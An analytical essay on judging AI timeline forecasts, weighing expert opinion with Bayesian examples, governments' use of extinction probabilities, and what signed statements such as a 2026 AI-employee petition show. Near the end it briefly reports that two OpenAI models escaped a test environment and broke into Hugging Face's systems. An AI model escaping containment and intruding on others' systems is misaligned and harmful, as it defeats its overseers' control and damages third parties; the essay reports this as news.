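Daniel Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes off during 2027. He later lengthened his forecasts, then shortened them again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI was getting better at programming faster than the three had expected. In August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before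 2029, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

After METR's report, the whole group judged that this would probably happen in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They took METR's figures to mean that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance.

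They deserve credit for publishing that miss, but their response is less convincing. One of their new forecasts keeps the old model, uses only the simulated futures that match METR's finding, and gives a median date of February 2027. A model that predicted the present so badly may also be wrong about what follows. Their simpler methods, such as extending recent trends, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

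The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI systems lack basic abilities to learn, and early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, mainly because of how fast AI has improved in fields like mathematics, where answers are easy to check (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel 2026). *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, by another sceptic, criticised the excitement about METR's earlier work, but now carries a note from its author that reads "It looks like I was wrong!"

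Others moved towards later dates. In 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but, after more thought, came to doubt that they make superintelligence likely in 2027.

These changes in both directions suggest that the forecasts respond to evidence, since people who believed regardless of it would not have moved to later dates when progress was slower than they expected. But several of the November changes rest on the same METR report, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent changes would be.

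In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks many of these people were making up for earlier failures to change their minds, since AI companies had been describing their own acceleration for months and METR's finding should have been expected. The averaging rule supports this complaint. Suppose someone gives superintelligence by 2028 a 30% chance and thinks it 80% likely that METR will find an acceleration. If it does, their estimate can rise to 37.5% at most (0.3 ÷ 0.8). Anyone who jumped from 30% to 50% either had thought the finding less likely than that or was reacting to something else.

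Some changes of mind have little to do with events. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential forecast of when AI would transform the world, once attributed a revision to thinking and conversation "rather than updates from events in the world". A commenter who quotes this in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* suspects social pressure, but Cotra may have found mistakes in the earlier reasoning. An outsider can't easily tell which, so a revision like this is weaker evidence than one that follows a measurement.

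### Direction, speed and scale

Williams offers a useful way to sort out what the evidence supports. He divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three claims, each of which combines a view about direction with one about speed and scale:

| Claim | Direction | Speed and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | AI will do more of the work of building AI | It will do most of it within a few years, and progress will speed up dramatically |
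| Superintelligence | AI will surpass people at more tasks | It will soon be far better than anyone at virtually every mental task |
| Transformation | AI will change how people live | It could fit a century of progress into a decade |

Williams is what he calls a responsible sceptic. He accepts that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do, and that AI is improving quickly. His doubts start from the observation that extraordinary events are rare and that claims about them need strong evidence. He concedes that no sceptical argument he knows, including this one, is decisive, and that even the best count only against the claims about speed and scale.

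The evidence for the predicted direction of AI progress is now strong, but predicting a direction is safer than predicting a date. Even Herbert Simon got the direction right in his failed 1965 forecast, and a forecaster whose dates keep proving wrong can always claim the same.

Speed is easier to test. Williams notes that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019, and every three to four months from 2024. The slower rate multiplies the length by about 3.3 in a year and the faster one by 8 to 16, so people can soon see which is continuing. Scale is harder to test in advance because nobody knows whether progress on software carries over to every other mental task.

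### "Not yet" and other ways to move the test

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls the loud safety debates of 2023 and 2024, when people warned of risks that did not arrive when predicted. In *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement), Lambert (2026) writes that the step from recent incidents to extinction "feels very religious". The danger may simply not have arrived yet, but any failed prophet could have said the same about their own prediction.

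The more confident someone was that the disaster would happen, the more the quiet years count against them. Someone who gave it a 10% chance each year should have put the chance of five quiet years in a row at 59% (0.9⁵), while someone who gave it 50% each year should have put it at 3%. Five quiet years are therefore little evidence against the first person's estimate, but the second person should have become much less confident. If they just pick a later date and stay as sure as before, they are behaving like Flew's explorer.

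A forecast can also be hard to disprove because its terms are vague or it depends on certain conditions. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds it unclear whether the term covers a range of abilities and, if so, which part of the range the company meant. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. This is fair, since forecasters can't be blamed for a pause that people chose, but it would be easy to blame a failed forecast on a minor delay. Bensinger and colleagues give sceptics a slightly clearer test, saying they would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

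Sceptics also change their tests. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that only a program with general intelligence could beat every human player at chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion without general intelligence, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess requires less of it than Hofstadter had thought. Similarly, *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading test but were still useless for most tasks. It is sensible to replace a bad test, but a sceptic who replaces every test that AI passes, and never becomes less sceptical, has made the same mistake as a prophet who keeps changing the date. *Parable of the Invisible Gardener* mentions the philosopher Randal Rauser's similar point that both atheists and theists sometimes defend their views with claims that nothing could refute.

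The best protection against this is to say in advance what evidence would change one's view. One forecaster did so in the title of a post on the reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* The forecaster would "radically shorten" their forecast if an Anthropic model called Mythos had really made the company's staff four times as productive.

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have also made testable predictions. In their debate with Patel, Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil predicted AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, with full automation most likely around 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Taking Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%, an outsider who initially trusts both equally should give Kokotajlo's view a probability of 71% if the explosion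 happens before 2029 (0.5 ÷ 0.7) and 38% if it doesn't (0.5 ÷ 1.3).

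## How much weight researchers' opinions deserve

A layperson who hears that most experts expect superintelligence should usually become more confident that it will come. How much more confident depends on whether the experts reached this view independently and whether people who doubted it would have become experts at all.

### A majority opinion in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Let H be the claim that superintelligence will arrive this century, and let E be what a group of experts thinks about it. In terms of odds, the rule is

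P(H | E) ÷ P(not H | E) = [P(H) ÷ P(not H)] × [P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)]

The first bracket is the odds, before hearing from the experts, that the claim is true, and the second is how many times more likely the experts are to hold their opinions if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a layperson gives the claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then asks ten experts, of whom seven believe it and three don't. Suppose also that each expert had a 60% chance of believing the claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. These numbers are invented for illustration. Each believer multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4) and each doubter divides them by 1.5. The three doubters cancel out three believers, and the remaining four multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5. The odds rise to about 5 to 9, a probability of 36%.

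Now suppose four of the seven believers are repeating what the same teacher told them. Their four opinions count as one, so the layperson has heard four independent opinions in favour and three against. The odds rise by a factor of only 1.5, and the probability goes from 10% to 14%.

Selection can have a larger effect. Suppose the experts form their views independently, but people who believe the claim are twice as likely as doubters to specialise in it. About 75% of specialists would then believe the claim if it were true, and 57% if it were false. Finding seven believers among ten specialists is not much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so it raises the probability of the claim only to 13%.

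If believers are four times as likely as non-believers to specialise, the layperson should expect 86% of specialists to believe a true claim and 73% to believe a false one. Seven out of ten is below both figures but closer to the second, so the probability that the claim is true falls to 5%, even though most of the experts believe it. If all ten believed it, the probability would rise to about 36%.

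| The ten experts, seven of whom believe the claim | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and unselected | 36% | 84% |
| Four of the believers share one source | 14% | 60% |
| Believers were twice as likely to specialise | 13% | 57% |
| Believers were four times as likely to specialise | 5% | 31% |

A person's starting probability matters about as much as the experts' opinions. Two people who hear the same ten opinions and adjust for them in the same way can still reach very different conclusions if they started with different probabilities.

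Asking more AI researchers helps less than it seems to, because they read the same papers. A survey of thousands may contain only a handful of independent opinions on superintelligence. If 70 out of 100 independent experts believed the claim, the odds would rise by a factor of 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million, and someone who started at 10% would become practically certain. Nobody should be that confident because of a survey of people who read the same papers.

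To allow for selection, a layperson has to estimate how large its effect is. Based on the PhilPapers figures, it may be as large as tenfold for philosophers of religion, but nobody has measured it for safety specialists. A layperson also has to know what the majority opinion is, which is hard to identify when AI researchers' answers about dates can shift by seventy years depending on how the question is worded.

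### Asking what trustworthy people would think

Few people will do such calculations. In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead proposed a rule that doesn't need them. He recommends believing what a wide range of trustworthy people would conclude if they cared about accuracy and had seen the same evidence. Applying the rule means finding out what such people already think, working out what information they may lack, and estimating how they would react to it.

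Beckstead wants to identify trustworthy people by signs that nearly everyone would accept, such as scientific achievement or success in a competitive business that rewards good predictions. He advises against relying on the people we find most impressive, because they tend to share our blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League-level education.

The rule avoids much of the selection problem, since people rarely succeed in business or chemistry because of what they think about superintelligence or God. It also gives more weight to what people conclude than to the reasons they give. Beckstead's example is a folk remedy from Java for children who couldn't see in the dark. Villagers dropped juice from a roasted lamb's liver into the children's eyes and then fed them the rest of the liver. They thought the drops were the treatment, but eating the liver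 gave the children the vitamin A they needed.

Beckstead says something similar about the bedtime prayers he grew up with. He thinks that giving thanks and going over the day's mistakes does people good, whether or not Christians' reasons for praying are correct. By the same reasoning, an experienced engineer who distrusts talk of an intelligence explosion may be right without being able to explain why. But the engineer's hunch deserves less respect than the villagers' judgment, because the villagers could see whether children recovered, and no engineer has seen how an intelligence explosion turns out.

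Muehlhauser adapted the rule in *Is my view contrarian?* and called his version "mildly extrapolated elite opinion". The extrapolation is mild because it means estimating what successful people would think if they had the relevant evidence, not if they knew everything. He saw that it is still hard to choose the people, guess their opinions and decide how much each opinion should count.

Guessing how other sensible people would respond to an argument is probably the hardest part of applying Beckstead's rule, because someone who finds the argument convincing will tend to assume that they would too. His safeguard is to try to convince them. The closest thing to a proper trial is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, in which the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, hardly changed their estimates. By Beckstead's rule, this counts against very high estimates of the danger. But Geoffrey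 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also meet his standard of trustworthiness, and they are very worried, so the rule supports a wide range of estimates without favouring any one of them.

Beckstead also expects people to try less hard to be accurate about religion, politics and philosophy than about their jobs, and to try less hard when the consequences of a mistake are far in the future. In 2013 this was a good reason not to put much trust in successful people's opinions about superintelligence, but it is weaker now that governments and investors have to make decisions about AI every month.

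### Judging the arguments, or refusing to

Some people prefer to judge the arguments for themselves. Beckstead quotes Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, who "never cared much about others' conclusions" and wanted only their reasoning. One clear advantage is that an argument's quality doesn't depend on selection effects among experts. A layperson can consider whether each of Chalmers's three premises is true without knowing how many specialists accept them.

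A good debater can make a false claim convincing. Beckstead imagines the world's cleverest creationist debating an ordinary high school student who accepts evolution. The student would lose badly but should hardly change their mind, because they know other people could have beaten the creationist.

Scott Alexander describes falling for such arguments in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around supposed collisions and near misses between planets, and found him obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He went on to read other eccentric historians, whose explanations of Noah's Flood each seemed unbeatable but contradicted one another. This convinced him that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and he decided to believe the professors.

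Bayes' rule supports that decision. If a reader finds the arguments for 90% of true theories and 90% of false ones convincing, being convinced should not change how likely they think a theory is. If the figure for false theories is 60%, being convinced multiplies the odds by 1.5, which would move someone from 10% to 14%. Listening to an argument is therefore useful only to people who can at least sometimes tell good arguments from bad ones.

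Alexander doesn't recommend this attitude for everything. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he is glad that some people never give up on arguments, because they discover when a basic belief is wrong. But he thinks most people are right to resist arguments. He mentions a man who became a religious fundamentalist because of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the better bet because the possible reward is infinite.

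This policy is harder to apply to superintelligence than to Velikovsky, because there is no consensus among professors. Williams, a sceptic, points out that pioneers of AI and people with impressive forecasting records take the idea seriously. Someone who ignores both the arguments and the experts keeps whatever beliefs they started with. A Catholic would stay Catholic, an atheist would stay an atheist, and a person who grew up thinking superintelligence was science fiction would still think so.

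A sensible layperson could combine all three approaches. They could start from what well-informed people outside the field think, move some way towards a specialist's view if the specialist answers objections well, and move less on subjects where they have been fooled before.

### Whether governments should use extinction probabilities

Governments also have to justify their decisions to people who disagree. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government that restricts the release of AI models owes the companies and researchers it burdens a better explanation than that some forecasters put the risk at 10%.

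Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

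A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of tiny risks are accurate, because ordinary scoring can't detect forecasters who exaggerate them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Showing reliably that the other forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

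Combining many people's forecasts doesn't remove a bias they share. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI forecasters probably do share one, since people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. If governments must use these forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust forecasting experts over AI experts. The results of the 2022 tournament have since weakened the case for that advice on the speed of AI progress, but not on extinction.

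Narayanan and Kapoor also see a resemblance to Pascal's wager. If extinction is almost infinitely bad, then even a minute chance of it seems to justify any precaution. This is a fair objection to anyone who reasons that way, but many estimates of the risk are not minute, and a government can take a 3% risk seriously without treating extinction as almost infinitely bad.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government has to act without reliable probabilities whichever policy it chooses. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay answered that without an estimate of the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

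Governments don't always need an exact probability. They can ask how high the risk would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. If a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and a measure costing C would remove a fraction r of the risk, the measure pays for itself when the probability of the catastrophe is above

C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose a government is considering a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, which is very roughly a year of the world's output. A measure costing $10 billion is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%, one costing $100 billion if it is above 1%, and one costing $1 trillion if it is above 10%. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the extinction risk from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. Either estimate would justify spending $10 billion but not $1 trillion, so the government would have to decide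 which group to believe only if the measure cost $100 billion.

These amounts are made up. Extinction would be a far greater loss than $100 trillion, and a larger figure would lower all three thresholds. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that both medians may be many times too high. They may be, but a government that does nothing for this reason is also relying on a judgment about the probability.

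Another reader of the essay raised the more awkward problem that the fraction r may be as hard to estimate as the risk. Companies already try to make their systems do what customers want, so it is unclear what would happen without safety measures and how much any new policy would add.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as a separate species. In November 2026 they founded a research organisation with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They still think the speed at which people and organisations adapt will limit its effects.

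They want to measure progress towards automated research by giving AI agents long, open-ended projects. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. They also want society to become better at withstanding AI's harms, which they call the most neglected defence. Neither proposal requires an estimate of the probability of extinction, so both are consistent with their 2024 argument. They now accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, though they object to people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

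### What a signature shows

Politicians often learn what researchers think from signed statements, which are easier to quote than surveys. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the best-known one on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but the leaders of Meta did not.

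A signature gives some information that a survey answer doesn't. The Center for AI Safety used email or personal contact to confirm the identities of the people who signed its *Statement on AI Risk*, and anyone can ask them what they meant. The signatories also saw the exact sentence they were endorsing and had time to think about it, so they are less likely than survey respondents to have made up an opinion on the spot. According to the statement's web page, the Center also wanted to create common knowledge. A researcher who worried in private could now see that eminent colleagues worried too, and that they knew this about one another.

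But a list of signatures doesn't record how many people read the statement and declined to sign, so even a very long list can't show whether most AI researchers agree. Surveys count people who disagree, and the organisers know how many people they invited, even if most never reply. The 2023 statement also gives no date or probability, so someone who thinks extinction has a 1% chance could sign it as readily as someone who thinks it is almost certain.

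The people on the list have very different kinds of knowledge. The Center sorts them into "AI scientists" and "other notable figures", such as Bill Gates, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and a US congressman. The names in the second group may show that the concern is respectable, but they add little evidence about what AI systems will do.

Two weeks later, on 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that the loudest warnings about generative AI were coming from its developers. Guterres (2023) said in his *opening remarks* on a policy brief about information integrity that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. "We must take those warnings seriously," he added, and mentioned plans for a global accord on governing AI. He didn't name the statement, but Fisher and Severini treat his remarks as a direct response to it.

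Guterres's version of the warning went further than the text. The signatories had listed extinction from AI as a global priority alongside nuclear war, which does not mean they thought the two risks were equally large. Fisher and Severini complain that he also presented the warning as the view of all experts, when they are deeply divided. Both criticisms are fair, but his conclusion was still reasonable, because a warning from the people who build a technology is a good reason to investigate, even if most of their colleagues disagree.

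On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They warn that automated AI research might make AI advance faster than people can understand or control, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of AI development. The petition had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The petition came soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

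This time somebody supplied a rough denominator. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
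| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

Some of the 96% of employees who didn't sign may never have seen the petition, and others may have agreed with it without wanting their names on it. Company employees also include lawyers and sales staff, not just researchers. Support could be almost anything above 4%, and only a survey of the same people could narrow it down.

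The signatories also disagree with one another, which the list of signatures doesn't show. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another company, would prefer that the companies first agree on something voluntarily. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must slow down to survive.

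Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the petition, thinks its organisers were right to be vague about the danger because this let more people sign. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the petition played down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. The analogy supports caution well, but engineers have seen many bridges collapse and can inspect the one in question.

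News reports can be less precise than the statements they describe. CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* (2026) described the petition as a call for the government to help slow the release of the most advanced models. The signatories ask only for the ability to slow development later, and several of them oppose slowing it now.

Signing was also less risky for employees of OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies endorsed the text. Sam Altman said that OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee who publicly contradicts their employer gives stronger evidence of sincere worry than one who signs what the chief executive has signed. The companies also have their own interest in rules that bind everyone, since these would bind their rivals.

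Four days before the petition, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, backed a letter in favour of AI models that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI later signed that letter too. A government can't just compare the number of signatures on the petition and the letter, because they address different questions and the same organisation can support both.

The petition gives a government a list of people with inside knowledge who have publicly said they are concerned. Officials could ask them for the data behind their concern, such as how much of the companies' research AI now does, and have independent evaluators check it, which would be more useful than collecting more signatures.

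A government also gives up much less by preparing for a slowdown than by ordering one, so a lower probability of danger is enough to justify preparing. Even a government that thought a dangerous acceleration unlikely could fund research into how countries might verify that a rival had slowed down. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who signed the petition, hopes that whatever comes of it won't become sprawling or excessive. His worry is reasonable, because an agency set up to slow AI in an emergency might start slowing it when there is no emergency.
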